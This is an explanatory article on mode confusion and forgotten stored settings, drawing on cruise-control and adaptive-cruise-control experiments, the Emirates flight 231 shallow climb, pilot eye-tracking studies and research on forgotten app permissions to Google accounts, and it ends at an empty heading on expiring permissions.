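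The choice of cruise control picture had no significant effect on whether people thought the car or the driver was controlling speed and distance, and answers varied widely whichever picture people saw. Adding a plain instruction did help. When the image included hands on a wheel and the words "Keep hands on steering wheel", 94.4 percent correctly answered that they had to keep their hands on the wheel, against 87.8 percent with the hands alone and 82.5 percent with neither. The last figure is probably too high, because the survey's introduction had already told everyone to keep their hands on the wheel. The images were also static, and all of them showed the same small cruise control and lane-keeping icons.

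The equivalent of that instruction for a stored speed might be "Will speed up to 70 when the road is clear". This states the consequence that a driver behind a slow van tends to forget. However, nobody in the study tested such a message, and it would take longer to read than a number.

On a real road, drivers can miss a change on the display entirely. Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, observed 16 people driving a modified Volvo near Gothenburg. The car offered manual driving, Level 2, and a Level 3 mode in which the driver could stop watching the road until the car asked for help. A hidden driver in the back seat acted as the Level 3 system. Three participants accidentally switched off Level 2 a total of six times by touching the brake or holding down the accelerator. They realised only after a while, from the display, and could not work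 out why it had happened. Wilson and colleagues, whose earlier road study the paper discusses, found that drivers often learned of such changes from the car's speed instead of the display, and missed an accidental switch-off even when a sound accompanied it.

Three of the 16 drivers were also unsure which mode the car was in after they took over from Level 3. Two had expected it to return to Level 2, which they had been using before, but it had switched to manual. This is the reverse of forgetting a set speed, because the drivers remembered the earlier mode but the car did not return to it. The sample is too small to estimate a rate, and all three cases came at a driver's first takeover, so practice may solve the problem.

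The newest of the Delft studies, *Do I have it?* (Mohammad, Kim and colleagues, 2026), examined whether owners even know which systems their cars have. It surveyed 1,487 American owners of cars from model year 2021 or later that, according to a catalogue, had both adaptive cruise control and lane keeping as standard equipment. Of the owners, 17.1 percent wrongly believed that their car lacked adaptive cruise control, and 29.4 percent that it lacked lane keeping. Those who were both right and confident tended to mention having used the system, clear feedback in the car, or an explanation from the dealer. The survey doesn't show whether clear feedback taught them about the system or whether they noticed the feedback because they were already using it.

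Most owners who don't know they have adaptive cruise control will never store a speed. They could still do so by accident, and they might well mistake a "70" on the dashboard for the speed limit. The risk of setting a speed by accident is one reason Ram tells drivers to switch the system off when they are not using it.

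## Experiments comparing a better display with a simpler machine

If a cruise control confuses drivers, its designers can make the display more informative or simplify the machine so that it has less to display. *Human-Automation Interaction Design for Adaptive Cruise Control Systems of Ground Vehicles* (Eom and Lee, 2015) compared the two approaches in a driving simulator.

They describe the adaptive cruise control (ACC) in most cars of the time as a machine with six states. Four match levels in Andre and Degani's model of ordinary cruise control: off, armed (on, with no speed set yet), cancelled (storing a set speed but not engaged) and override. The other two, speed control on a clear road and gap control behind another vehicle, replace that model's active level.

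A common display groups these states into four modes and treats override as part of "active". It fails the kind of formal test that Degani and Heymann developed, because it shows the same mode for states that respond differently to the pedals. Eom and Lee found two designs that pass. Their five-mode version doesn't change the machine and displays override as a separate mode. Their three-mode version removes the armed and override states from the machine, so pressing the ACC button starts speed control immediately and pressing either pedal cancels it.

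| State of the machine | Five-mode version | Four-mode version | Three-mode version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Off | Off |
| Armed | Armed | Armed | No such state |
| Cancelled | Cancelled | Cancelled | Cancelled |
| Override | Override | Active | No such state |
| Speed control | Active | Active | Active |
| Gap control | Active | Active | Active |

A display with fewer modes is not necessarily better. An older three-mode display showed "standby" for both armed and cancelled, although "resume" works in only one of those states. In an earlier study by the same group, drivers made fewer mistakes with the five-mode display than with that one. Three modes are enough for the new version because its machine has fewer states.

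### Questions with the display covered

The 40 drivers were between 20 and 65 years old and had little experience of cruise control. An experimenter explained the system and its modes in detail. Each driver practised and then tried all three versions, in an order that varied between drivers. The simulated car steered itself so the drivers could concentrate on speed.

Ten events occurred on each drive, such as a car cutting in, a red light or a sign for roadworks. After each one, the experimenter covered the display, stopped the simulation, and asked the driver which mode the system was in and why they thought so. The experimenter then uncovered the display and asked again. Each version therefore produced 400 answers from memory and 400 with the display visible.

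| | Five modes | Four modes | Three modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with the display covered | 83.5% | 83.5% | 95.5% |
| Correct with the display in view | 90% | 91.8% | 99% |
| Wrong answers overall | 13% | 12% | 3% |
| Drivers who reported confusion | 31 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

Seeing the display helped drivers name the mode correctly in every version, but simplifying the machine helped more. They were correct more often with the three-mode version's display covered than with either other version's display visible. All 40 drivers liked the three-mode version best.

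The five-mode version did no better than the four-mode one (the small difference was not statistically significant, p = 0.394), even though only the five-mode version had passed the formal test. Eom and Lee suggest that the flaw it fixed had caused few mistakes. Many drivers also failed to understand the extra mode. When the system was in override, 74 percent of answers were right with the display covered and 77 percent with it in view.

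The override errors are the ones that matter on an exit ramp. In 8 of the 35 answers they gave about override while looking at the display, drivers said the system was armed or cancelled, modes in which it would not take over when they lifted their foot. They made these errors even though their display, unlike Degani's, distinguished override from the other modes.

### Drivers who did not know what the set speed meant

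Drivers had the most trouble with the armed mode. In the five-mode version, they mistook armed for active in 35 percent of answers with the display covered, but only 9 percent when they looked at it. However, answers mistaking armed for cancelled rose from 11 to 26 percent. In the four-mode version, answers mistaking armed for active fell from 20 to 2 percent, while those mistaking it for cancelled rose from 14 to 23 percent. The increases amount to only six extra answers out of 43 and four out of 44, though they occurred in both versions.

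These drivers could tell from the display that the system was not controlling the car, but not whether it had a speed to return to. Eom and Lee attribute this to the similar colours of the two modes' lettering, orange and red, and to the drivers' poor understanding of how the modes differ. They also found that drivers did not realise the text "Set 70 km/h" was related to the mode. According to their discussion of the results, this text is present when the system is cancelled and absent when it is armed, so a driver who understood it could have known whether there was a speed to return to. According to their description of the display, however, the text disappears on cancellation, so it is uncertain exactly what the drivers saw.

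Some drivers made the opposite mistake and mistook the cancelled mode for the armed mode. They thought that braking had erased the set speed, when the car still held it. With the display covered, this mistake accounted for 19 of 148 answers about the cancelled mode in the five-mode version and 20 of 126 in the four-mode version. With the display in view, it accounted for 9 of 147 and 14 of 128, respectively. A driver who thinks the car has no stored speed has no reason to be careful with "resume".

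By Eom and Lee's counts, most of the three-mode version's advantage with the display in view came from having no armed mode to confuse with cancelled. Of the 33 wrong answers with the four-mode version, 24 mixed up those two modes. Without those 24 errors, the four-mode version would have 9 wrong answers and the three-mode version 4, a small difference out of 400. With the display covered, the four-mode version would still have 40 wrong answers after excluding such mix-ups, compared with 18 for the three-mode version.

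Drivers using the three-mode version had an easier test because they had fewer answers to choose from, but they also had less to know. In the other versions, a driver who presses "resume" while the system is armed gets no response. Eom and Lee describe what could happen if she assumes it worked. When another car cuts in front of her, she waits for her own car to slow down, but it doesn't.

Some confused drivers could not work out the mode even from the display. Nine drivers of the five-mode version said that looking at the display had cleared up their confusion. Another 12 said they still had the mode wrong after looking, and they turned the ACC off and on again. Turning it off puts the system in a state the driver is sure of.

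### What the simpler machine gave up

In the three-mode version, pressing the accelerator cancels ACC, so a driver who speeds up and later lifts her foot on an exit ramp slows down. This prevents the problem Degani ran into, regardless of what the driver remembers. But the system still stores the set speed when she cancels ACC, so "resume" would frighten the driver on the country road just as before.

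The change also made a new error possible. A driver who presses the accelerator to overtake now has to press "resume" afterwards, and if she forgets, the car will not keep its distance from the next vehicle. With the display covered, drivers of the three-mode version thought ACC was active when it was cancelled in 13 of 168 answers, or 8 percent, compared with about 2 percent in each of the other versions. Drivers who made this mistake said they could not tell whether ACC was active without looking. Once they looked, the figure for the three-mode version fell to 2 percent, so drivers of the simpler machine still needed the display to avoid one of the more dangerous errors.

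The armed state was also useful because a driver who hit the ACC button by accident did not immediately hand over control of the speed. The drivers did not seem to value this. When asked why they disliked the version they ranked last, 38 of the 40 said the armed mode was unnecessary, while only four said override was.

The experiment measured how well inexperienced drivers could name a mode moments after something had happened to it. Each session lasted less than an hour, and no driver stored a speed, drove through town traffic for half an hour, and then returned to that speed. The experimenter asked about the mode but never about the stored speed. The results are good evidence that people misunderstand these displays, but they provide little evidence about how well a display reminds a driver of a setting she once understood and has since forgotten.

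Experience may help with some of this. The American road safety agency NHTSA tested early buyers of ACC and found that they made few critical errors. But only two of them knew that the ACC in their own car did not detect stopped vehicles.

### When new wording was enough

A better display sometimes solves the problem without any change to the machine. In *A Study on Mode Confusions in Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, Ahn, Yang and Lee (2015) tested ten students in a simulator with a display based on that of a Hyundai Equus. When the driver braked, the system went into standby and the text "Set 50 km/h" disappeared, but the word "ACC" stayed lit. The design had passed a formal test, yet the students confused active with standby in 19 percent of their answers. In 10 of the 31 answers they gave during standby, they thought the system was following the car ahead.

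The students said that the lit "ACC" made them feel the system was still working, and that the set speed text did not seem to mean much. Ahn and colleagues therefore made the word "ACC" change to "Standby". A third of the students' standby answers had been wrong with the original display, but when they drove the same events again with the new one, they made no mode errors. Practice probably accounts for some of the improvement, as the researchers acknowledge, but the new word also named the mode directly.

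Making a number disappear is evidently a poor way to signal that a setting has been erased. When a Prius silently erases the set speed, the words "no speed stored" would probably help its owner more than a blank space.

In *Mode awareness of a dual-mode adaptive cruise control system*, Furukawa, Inagaki and colleagues (2003) hid the state of an ACC with two operating modes in a simple simulator and made it stop detecting the vehicle ahead. Some participants had difficulty predicting what the system would do in complicated situations, and the researchers used these difficulties to work out what a display should tell drivers. They claimed only that this information may improve mode awareness, although Eom and Lee cite the experiment as showing that a clear display is highly effective against mode confusion. A second experiment compared different speed ranges for the system and suggested that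 designers may be able to make ACC more convenient without confusing drivers more.

### States that a designer cannot remove

In *Evaluating a Specification for its Support of Mode Awareness*, Byrnes and Sturton argue for attending to the machine first, because even a perfectly designed interface cannot prevent mode confusion if the system changes state unpredictably. To look for such problems before anyone has designed a display, they turned the 2018 ISO standard for ACC into a formal model and had software search it for violations of four rules. One rule is that the mode should change only when the driver does something. Another is that the same command in the same mode should always lead to the same next mode.

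The search found 116 violations. Byrnes and Sturton then modelled eight traffic situations, with cars ahead and behind, in which a driver acts on a mistaken belief about the mode and corrects herself after a delay. They judged 62 of the violations potentially dangerous because this driver could crash from starting positions where a driver who knew the mode would not.

These numbers describe the standard, not any particular car. Where the standard was vague, the model allowed every possible next mode, but a manufacturer would have to choose one. In the model, the driver can also see only the car's speed, whereas a good display would show some of the hidden conditions.

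Some violations are also the reason people buy the system. ACC has to switch automatically from holding a speed to following a vehicle, and back again when the road clears. Eom and Lee could remove the armed state because it only waited for another button press, but they kept both speed control and gap control. For the switch between those two, a designer can only try to show the driver what the automation is doing.

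### Showing what the automation is doing

In *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, Seppelt and Lee (2006) tested a display of the automation's changing situation with 24 drivers in a simulator. Some drivers had the display and the others had none. It showed a yellow shape on a small dashboard screen. The shape sank as the gap to the car ahead shrank, widened as the driver's car closed in faster, and grew taller as a collision came nearer. Dashed lines marked the limits of the ACC's braking, which could use only a third of the car's braking power.

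In heavy traffic, the car ahead sometimes braked harder than the ACC could match. When this happened, drivers with the display braked sooner and at a more consistent distance. They had no collisions, compared with five among the drivers without it. But the display did not significantly change the overall proportion of safe and unsafe interventions, so the collision figures are the strongest evidence for the display.

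The display made no detectable difference in the rain, where the failure was more like a surprise from a stored setting. The rain stopped the radar from detecting vehicles for up to about five seconds at a time, so the ACC sped up towards its set speed of 55 mph. During these failures the shape on the screen froze, and its colour faded as the rain grew heavier. It did not show that the car was about to accelerate, or to what speed. This was a weak test, though, because drivers often turned the ACC off in the rain, leaving only 46 brake responses to analyse.

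Seppelt and Lee did not compare their picture with the displays in production cars. They reasoned that, for these tasks, showing a set speed or gap setting that never changes during the drive would help little more than showing nothing. That reasoning is fair for a driver who needs to know how hard the car ahead is braking. But a driver deciding whether to press "resume" needs to know the set speed, and the yellow shape would not help her with that.

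They also concluded that informing drivers may be more effective than warning them, but the experiment can't establish this because no group received warnings. It is evidence against the concern that continuous information overloads people. Participants answered spoken questions about restaurants while driving. In the rain, those with the display took an average of 2.9 seconds to answer, compared with 4.1 seconds for those without it, and were no less accurate.

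Each drive contained as many as 44 failures in 20 minutes, which gave drivers a good reason to watch the screen. Seppelt and Lee thought their display might help even more on real roads, where failures are rare and drivers grow complacent. But drivers might also stop looking at it. Seppelt and Lee's 2019 follow-up, *Keeping the driver in the loop*, again found that continuous feedback can prompt people to act early, provided designers consider how much looking and thinking it demands.

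### Modes that someone has to hold

Drivers can ignore all these displays. *The prevention of mode errors through sensory feedback* (Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton, 1992) describes an experiment with a signal that is much harder to ignore. It used the sort of text editor in which Norman had found many of his mode errors. Twelve experienced users of the editor and 12 newcomers had to move through a text in one mode and switch to another to type a string of letters after every word in capitals. Every few seconds another computer beeped, and they had to click on a number there before going back to the text.

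In some conditions, participants changed modes by pressing keys, and in others they held down a foot pedal for as long as they wanted to type. The researchers tested each method with and without a mode display, which turned the whole screen dark pink during typing.

Both the pedal and the pink screen reduced mode errors, but the pedal had the larger effect. It accounted for 11 to 16 percent of the variation in errors, depending on the counting method, while the screen colour accounted for 4 to 5 percent. People also got back to work faster after an interruption with the pedal, but the screen colour made no detectable difference. A small number on a dashboard may therefore also fail to catch a distracted driver's attention.

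A second experiment tested whether the advantage came from using a foot or from having to hold the pedal down. Fifteen experienced users compared the original pedal with one that they pressed once to start typing and again to stop. They made significantly more errors with the second pedal, which was no better than the keyboard on the researchers' stricter count of errors. This suggests that holding the pedal down reduced errors, because users could feel which mode the editor was in throughout.

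The stricter count left out extra presses of the "escape" key. Experienced users often pressed it when they returned to the text, to make sure they had left typing mode. Like the drivers who turned the ACC off and on, they found it easier to put the machine into a known state than to find out which state it was in. This is a useful safeguard if it takes little effort and does no harm, but people only do it when they have some doubt.

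The held pedal has limits. People sometimes pressed or released it a fraction of a second too early or too late, and a single pedal can distinguish only two modes. Someone also has to be there to hold it, so it could not keep an email assistant working while the user is out. Some participants expected their foot to get tired. Sellen and colleagues replied that holding down a car's accelerator is not usually tiring except over extremely long distances, but those are the journeys for which people want cruise control. If cruise control worked only while the driver held a pedal, she could not forget a stored speed, but she also could not rest her foot.

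## An altitude left on a cockpit panel

A stored setting may also have misled the trained crew of Emirates flight 231, which left Dubai for Washington on 19 December 2021 with 372 people on board. While preparing the cockpit, the commander found a wrong altitude on a panel and corrected it. After take-off, the aircraft barely climbed.

### Thirty-two seconds

The panel was the mode control panel, which sits below the windscreen and is where the pilots choose the automation's modes. Its four small windows show the altitude, speed, vertical speed and heading the pilots have selected. These settings also affect the flight director, a pair of magenta bars on the pilot's main display. A pilot flying by hand follows the bars, which show how far to raise or lower the nose and how far to bank.

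The sequence of events comes from *Shallow Initial Climb After Take-off* (2022), a preliminary report by the United Arab Emirates' Air Accident Investigation Sector. The commander told investigators that she had noticed the altitude selector at 0000 feet and set it to 4,000, the initial altitude for the planned departure. The flight data recorder confirms that setting.

The Boeing 777 lifted off at 23:10:29 UTC. The commander, who had over 6,500 hours on the type, said she followed the flight director. The aircraft climbed at no more than about 800 feet per minute, too slowly for the published departure route. Thirty-two seconds after lift-off, the crew selected the take-off/go-around switch, and the flight director then showed a climb. As the aircraft accelerated towards 250 knots, it exceeded the speed limit for its flap setting. The crew continued to Washington and landed normally, and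 an inspection there found no damage.

An aircraft climbing at 800 feet per minute gains only about 430 feet in 32 seconds. The aviation news site The Air Current found from public tracking data that the aircraft was at 175 feet over a neighbourhood 1.7 nautical miles beyond the runway. A similar flight two days later passed the same point at 1,550 feet.

### How a zero could outlast its correction

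The investigators named no cause in their preliminary report. The usual explanation rests on a notice that Emirates sent its 777 pilots on 27 December, reproduced in AeroInside's *Emirates B773 at Dubai on Dec 20th 2021, overran runway on departure*. The notice said that if the selected altitude is within 20 feet of the altitude on the pilot's display when the first flight director switch is turned on, the system engages altitude hold, labelled "ALT". Emirates wrote that crews had sometimes left the selected altitude at the airport's elevation, and told them not to do this after landing or shutting down.

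Dubai's airport is close to sea level, so 0000 could meet that condition. If it did, the sequence would have been as follows.

| Event | Altitude window | Vertical mode |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier crew leaves the aircraft | 0000 | None |
| A pilot switches on the flight director | 0000 | Altitude hold, near 0 feet |
| The commander corrects the altitude | 4,000 | Altitude hold, near 0 feet |
| The aircraft takes off | 4,000 | Altitude hold, near 0 feet |
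| The crew selects take-off/go-around | 4,000 | Take-off/go-around |

On this account, the correction would have failed because the system had already used the wrong number to choose a mode. It compares the two altitudes when the pilot turns on the switch, and changing the number afterward does not repeat the comparison. Two pilots who knew the 777's navigation systems well told The Air Current that the flight director stays locked to the earlier altitude until someone resets it or selects another mode.

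In altitude hold, the flight director guides the pilot to stay at one altitude. Certain other modes, used for climbing or descending, level the aircraft off at the altitude selected in the window. Setting 4,000 in the window during altitude hold therefore does not start a climb.

If the commander had set 4,000 feet before anyone switched on the flight director, the selected altitude would have been thousands of feet from the displayed one, and the system would have entered take-off mode. The investigators describe take-off mode as the usual result of switching on a flight director on the ground when both are off. The other way to select it on the ground is to press the take-off/go-around switch above 80 knots, so pressing the switch at the very start of the take-off run would not have cleared the problem.

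An earlier crew may have left the zero there as a precaution. A former Emirates 777 pilot told The Air Current that crews had been known to reset the altitude to 0000 and the speed to 100 before leaving the aircraft. Another called this a "bad habit" that some crews had adopted to keep the next crew from departing with the wrong settings. Their reasoning resembles that of a carmaker whose cars erase the set speed. But zero is still an altitude setting, and at an airport near sea level the aircraft can hold it.

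### What the evidence supports

This explanation fits the flight well but is unconfirmed. Emirates did not mention flight 231 in its notice. The preliminary report describes altitude hold, but lists only two other ways of engaging it and leaves out the 20-foot rule. It also does not give the altitude on the pilots' displays when the flight director came on, or establish whether that happened before or after the commander set 4,000.

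The effect of selecting take-off/go-around supports the explanation. According to the Air Accident Investigation Sector, the displayed modes changed to take-off/go-around, which suggests that the aircraft had been in a different mode. The flight director then showed a climb, as it would if the crew had just released it from altitude hold.

The commander said she had noticed the zero, and both the flight recorder and the tracking data show 4,000 selected by the time of take-off. This evidence counts against a simpler account that circulated soon after the flight, in which nobody noticed the zero and the crew took off with it still selected. AeroInside took the airline's notice to suggest that the crew had overlooked the previous crew's setting.

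The cockpit voice recorder had overwritten its audio, so investigators could not hear whether either pilot read the mode aloud. They left the root cause and the crew's performance to a final report, which does not seem to have been published.

### A correct number beside the wrong mode

If the explanation is right, the display of the stored setting worked. The commander saw a number that someone else had left, recognised that it was wrong and replaced it. A driver who noticed an unexpected 110 on her dashboard and lowered it to 60 before pressing "resume" would have prevented the surprise. In the 777, the same correction removed the visible sign of the problem but not its effect.

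A display can show a stored value correctly while the machine continues in a mode that an earlier value triggered. Rechecking the value does not reveal the problem, because the value is correct. The pilot also has to check the mode and know that correcting one may not correct the other.

The 777 displays its modes on the flight mode annunciator, a row of short labels above the artificial horizon on each pilot's main display. On this account, the vertical mode label would have read "ALT" instead of "TOGA" (take-off/go-around) while the aircraft was still on the ground. The horizontal bar of the flight director would probably have been out of place too, since in take-off mode it starts at eight degrees nose-up. One Emirates pilot told The Air Current that the crew should have caught the problem.

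Degani's cruise control gave him no indication that it was engaged, but the 777's crew had the information in two places, the number on the panel and the mode on the annunciator. Randy Mumaw, a human factors specialist then at Boeing, had warned two decades earlier in *What's it doing now?* (2000) that this separation could lead pilots to monitor the automation inadequately.

Even a pilot who reads both the mode label and the selected altitude may misunderstand them. "ALT" beside a selected altitude of 4,000 could look like a plan to level off at 4,000. The label shows the kind of control but not the altitude the system is holding. Since Sarter and Woods raised the problem of missed mode changes, eye-tracking experiments have measured how often pilots look at the annunciator and what they do when they see a wrong mode.

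### Looking at a wrong mode and leaving it

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens reported the best-known of these experiments in 2007. According to Mumaw's early description, ten captains and ten first officers from two American airlines flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator on a one-hour flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The pilots, who all flew only the 747-400 in their jobs, used real airline checklists and procedures. An experimenter took the other pilot's role, so the results show what one pilot notices without the usual help from a colleague.

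One part of the experiment closely resembled the suspected problem in Dubai. During the cruise, the researchers put the aircraft in VNAV ALT, a mode in which it would hold its altitude instead of starting down at the programmed point. To descend as planned, the pilots needed a different mode, VNAV PTH, and only four of the 20 made sure they had it in time.

The eye tracker showed that nine of the other 16 had looked at the VNAV ALT label without acting on it. The remaining seven either did not look at it or did so while the tracker was losing data. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, add that many of the pilots who failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why the aircraft had stayed level. The nine may not have registered which version of the mode they were seeing or known what it would do. A brighter label might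 help with the first problem but would do little for the second.

The researchers also changed a label three times on each flight, so that for several minutes it showed the wrong mode for that phase. *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020) reports that pilots looked at the false label on 31 of the 60 occasions, but a pilot pointed out the error only once. The test was a little unfair if only the label changed, because a pilot who trusted the aircraft's behaviour over its label would have seen nothing wrong. But it does show that eye-tracking evidence of a pilot looking straight at an error doesn't establish that the pilot noticed it.

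Pilots also often failed to look at genuine mode changes within 20 seconds, even though a green box appears around the new label on the 747-400 for the first ten seconds.

| Type of mode change | Pilots did not look within 20 seconds |
|---|---|
| The pilot selected the mode | 34% |
| Automatic and expected | 31% |
| Automatic and less expected | 40% |

The first figure is the least worrying, because a pilot who has just pressed a button usually knows which mode she asked for. The last matters more, because a pilot can learn of an unexpected change only from the display or from what the aircraft does next. A pilot who doesn't look directly at the display may still notice a change. Mumaw and Billman point out that pilots pick up some information from the edge of their vision, particularly when something moves, but they are unlikely to notice a short text label this way.

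### Calling out a mode without reading it

Many airlines require pilots to say each mode change aloud so that both know about it, even if one overlooks it on the display. In a study summarised by Mumaw and colleagues, Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker (2006) tested the practice with six crews in a Boeing 737 simulator. Each crew flew from Amsterdam to London twice, swapping roles, for a total of 12 flights and 521 mode changes. Company policy required pilots to notice a change, check it on the annunciator and then call it out.

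The pilots called out 146 of the changes, but in 114 of those cases the pilot speaking had not looked at the annunciator first. The crews discussed another 44 changes less formally, again mostly without looking first. They made no recorded comment on nearly two-thirds of the changes.

A pilot who calls out a mode without looking is reporting the one she expects. She will usually be right, so the habit is easy to keep. But when a different mode is active, her callout may reassure the other pilot. The spoken check of the speed bugs that Hutchins described would have the same weakness if pilots recited the speeds from memory.

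The eye tracker recorded usable data for 418 of the mode changes, and the pilots did not look at 40 percent of these within 20 seconds. That is close to the rates in the 747 experiment, even though these pilots flew as full crews. Six crews are too few to give a reliable figure for airline pilots generally, and both experiments took place in simulators. Their similar results are still good evidence that pilots often miss the annunciator in ordinary flying.

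### Knowing which label to expect

Pilots do look at the annunciator when they have a reason to. Mumaw and colleagues report that 20 Airbus A320 pilots in one experiment spent about 2 percent of their time looking at it during an approach with the autopilot on, and 16 percent when they had to abandon a landing and climb away. During that manoeuvre, pilots need to know whether the new modes have engaged.

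Mumaw and colleagues argue that good monitoring means comparing what the instruments show with what the pilot expects them to show. They interviewed ten highly experienced airline pilots about difficult situations, such as having to start a descent late. In the researchers' account of a late descent, a skilled pilot works out which mode should engage when the descent begins and which should follow near the planned path. The pilot then looks for each mode's label on the annunciator, and so is less likely to overlook it.

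The same method would work before take-off. A pilot who checks whether the annunciator reads "TOGA" will find "ALT" and see that the aircraft is not ready to climb, even if she has never heard of the 20-foot rule and doesn't know how the fault arose. She would miss the fault if she checked only the altitude, because 4,000 is the right setting.

Expectation can also mislead a pilot during a habitual check, even when the checklist includes the right item. Mumaw and Billman give the example of Spanair flight 5022, which crashed after its crew did not notice during a visual check that the flaps were in the wrong position for take-off.

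### Putting the mode next to the number

Another approach is to redesign the display so that pilots see the mode when they look at something they already check. Pupil Labs' *Augmented visualization cues on primary flight display facilitating pilots’ monitoring performance* describes a test of one such design, in which a green border appeared around readings such as airspeed, altitude or heading after the autopilot changed mode. Pilots faced several unexpected mode changes during a simulated landing. With the new display, they looked more often but for shorter periods. Pupil Labs made the eye tracker used in the test, so it has an interest in presenting such research favourably.

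An earlier simulator experiment tested green borders on a Boeing 777 display with 20 people, 12 of them qualified pilots. The borders marked whatever the automation was controlling, and the old text labels stayed in place. Across five flight situations, participants' glances were shorter with the new display and they reported a lower workload. The experimenters took this as a sign that the display was easier to interpret.

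That is encouraging, but the participants were told to call out every label change and did not have to explain what the new mode would do. The nine pilots who looked at VNAV ALT and took no action failed at a later step. The experiment also covered only flights with the autopilot on, whereas the commander in Dubai was flying by hand with the flight director.

On the runway, a border around the altitude would at least have shown that the automation was already controlling it, but she might still have assumed it was aiming for 4,000 feet. The words "holding 0 feet" would have made the conflict obvious, though neither experiment tested a label like that.

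Emirates told crews to keep the airport's elevation out of the altitude window, but did not change the display or the machine. The instruction prevents the problem only if every crew follows it, because the next crew starts with whatever altitude the last one left. A flight director that could not enter altitude hold on the ground, or that left the mode when a pilot selected a new altitude before take-off, would prevent the problem without relying on the previous crew.

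## Account permissions that people forget they granted

An app can keep access to a person's email for years, whereas a wrong altitude that a crew leaves on a panel affects the next flight. When someone signs up for a mail scheduler, for example, a Google screen lists what the app would be allowed to do with the account, and one click gives it standing permission to do so.

Researchers have tested how well people keep track of the account permissions they grant to apps. These apps resemble AI agents because they can act while the user is away. One common Google permission lets an app "read, compose, send, and permanently delete" all of a person's Gmail. An email assistant with this permission could decline an invitation to a birthday dinner.

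### What people remembered granting

*Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (Balash, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 432 Google users, 52 percent of whom recalled giving a third-party app access to their account. For a second survey, 214 of the 432 installed a browser extension that read Google's list of apps with access, so the researchers could compare their memories with the record. Of the 95 returning participants who had answered "no" or "unsure" when asked whether they had ever granted such access, 52 had at least one app on the list.

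Of the 214 people, 143 had granted apps access to their accounts. Those 143 had a median of three apps each, though one person had 49. The permissions were 285 days old on average, and the oldest was nearly seven years old.

These 143 people then answered survey questions about their newest app, their oldest and one chosen at random. A third could not recall authorising at least one of them. Forty-nine percent had not known that at least one of the apps could use data in their account. These people may have remembered the app without taking in what they had allowed it to do, and a reminder that shows only the app's name would not help them. One participant said of the consent screen, "It was a pop up so I didn't consider it much at all."

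People were no worse at recalling their oldest app than their newest, probably because half of them had used the oldest within the past week. The recall figures may be too high, since everyone had spent a minute looking through the list before answering.

After seeing the list, 43 percent of participants wanted to remove at least one app, mostly apps they no longer used. The odds of wanting to remove an app were about six times lower if the participant had used it in the past month. Whether they remembered authorising it made no detectable difference after controlling for recent use and other factors.

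Some users thought they had already revoked an app's access to their Google account by deleting the app from their phone, and were annoyed to find that it still had access. The commander in Dubai may have run into the same problem when she corrected the altitude.

Ninety-five percent of participants said the list helped them understand which apps were linked to their account, but 80 percent of those with apps said they rarely or never reviewed them. The researchers did not ask whether participants had ever opened the page before. Afterwards, 71 percent of all participants said they planned to review their apps in six months. They stated this intention just after a researcher had sent them to the page, and Balash and colleagues warn that participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

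### A message that arrives unasked

*Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!* (Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues, 2015) reports a 22-day field study of 23 Android users on their own phones. In the first week, the study software only logged how often apps used personal data. In the second, participants also had AppOps, a permission manager that Google had hidden in some versions of Android. It listed which apps had used which data and let participants block that access.

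In the last eight days, a full-screen message also appeared once a day at a random time between 11am and 8pm. Each message covered location, contacts, the calendar or the call log. It showed how many apps had used that data and how many times, and named three of those apps. One button opened AppOps, another showed a count for every app, and a third left the settings unchanged.

| | AppOps alone (7 days) | AppOps and daily messages (8 days) |
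|---|---|---|
| Participants who opened AppOps | 22 of 23 | 22 of 23 |
| Times they opened it | 51 | 69, of which 53 followed a message |
| Participants who restricted a permission | 15 of 23 | 16 of 23, of whom 14 did so in response to a message |
| Permissions they restricted | 272 | 122, of which 95 followed a message |

The paper's abstract puts the share who restricted permissions after the messages began at 58 percent, slightly below either count in its results.

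AppOps did surprisingly well on its own, given how seldom Google users review their apps. But the researchers had just emailed and texted every participant to say that it was available and where to find it. On the tenth day of the study, 39 percent of participants opened AppOps, and by the fourteenth only 4 percent did.

The messages led five participants who had restricted nothing in the previous week to restrict permissions, and 11 who had already restricted some to restrict more. The experiment cannot show how much better a message is than a list, because everyone had the list first and there was no comparison group. Participants had already dealt with the permissions that bothered them most before the messages began, which may explain why the number of restrictions fell.

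All eight interviewed participants said the counts had caught their attention. One read that apps had used his data 4,182 times and felt that his own phone was following him. He blocked a weather app that kept checking his location, then removed it. An ordinary permission list would have shown him that the app was allowed to access his location, but not that it had done so thousands of times within days.

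Even so, participants ignored 41 of the 125 messages and made restrictions in response to only 17, partly because some messages came at bad times. One message covered a running app during a run, and the confused runner dismissed it at once. Another participant, busy at work, pressed "keep sharing" to get rid of a message. She said she would normally have changed her settings, so a system would have been wrong to treat her answer as renewed permission.

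Participants were also less likely to open their settings when a second message about the same kind of data arrived four days after the first. Almuhimedi and colleagues could not tell whether people would keep responding over a longer period.

### Location reminders on ordinary phones

Apple and Google have built similar messages into their phones. Since iOS 13, released in 2019, iPhones have periodically shown owners a map of where an app has tracked them in the background, with a choice of whether to let it continue. Android 10 added a reminder that appears after an app uses the phone's precise location in the background, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Background location access reminder*.

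The available figures on their effect come from the advertising trade. PhoneArena's *New feature has dropped the collection of iOS users' location data* reports a 68 percent fall, according to Location Sciences, which verifies location data. In Digiday's *Apple's new privacy features have further rattled the location-based ad market*, the head of Teemo, which makes tracking software for apps, says the share of users who allow tracking while an app is closed was often below 50 percent, down from nearly 100 percent three years earlier. The head of another firm told Digiday he had seen no change in the amount of data on sale.

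These companies had money at stake. Besides adding the reminders, Apple stopped apps from offering "always allow" when they first ask for a person's location, as MacRumors' *Apple Responds to Report on iOS 13's Frequent Location Tracking Reminders* (2019) explains. Some of the fall must therefore have come from people who never gave permission, and the figures do not separate them from people who withdrew it after a reminder.

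MacRumors also cites a Wall Street Journal report that some iPhone users found the reminders frustrating and that developers feared they would put people off their apps. Someone who shares her location with her family on purpose gains little from being asked about it repeatedly.

### Letting permissions expire

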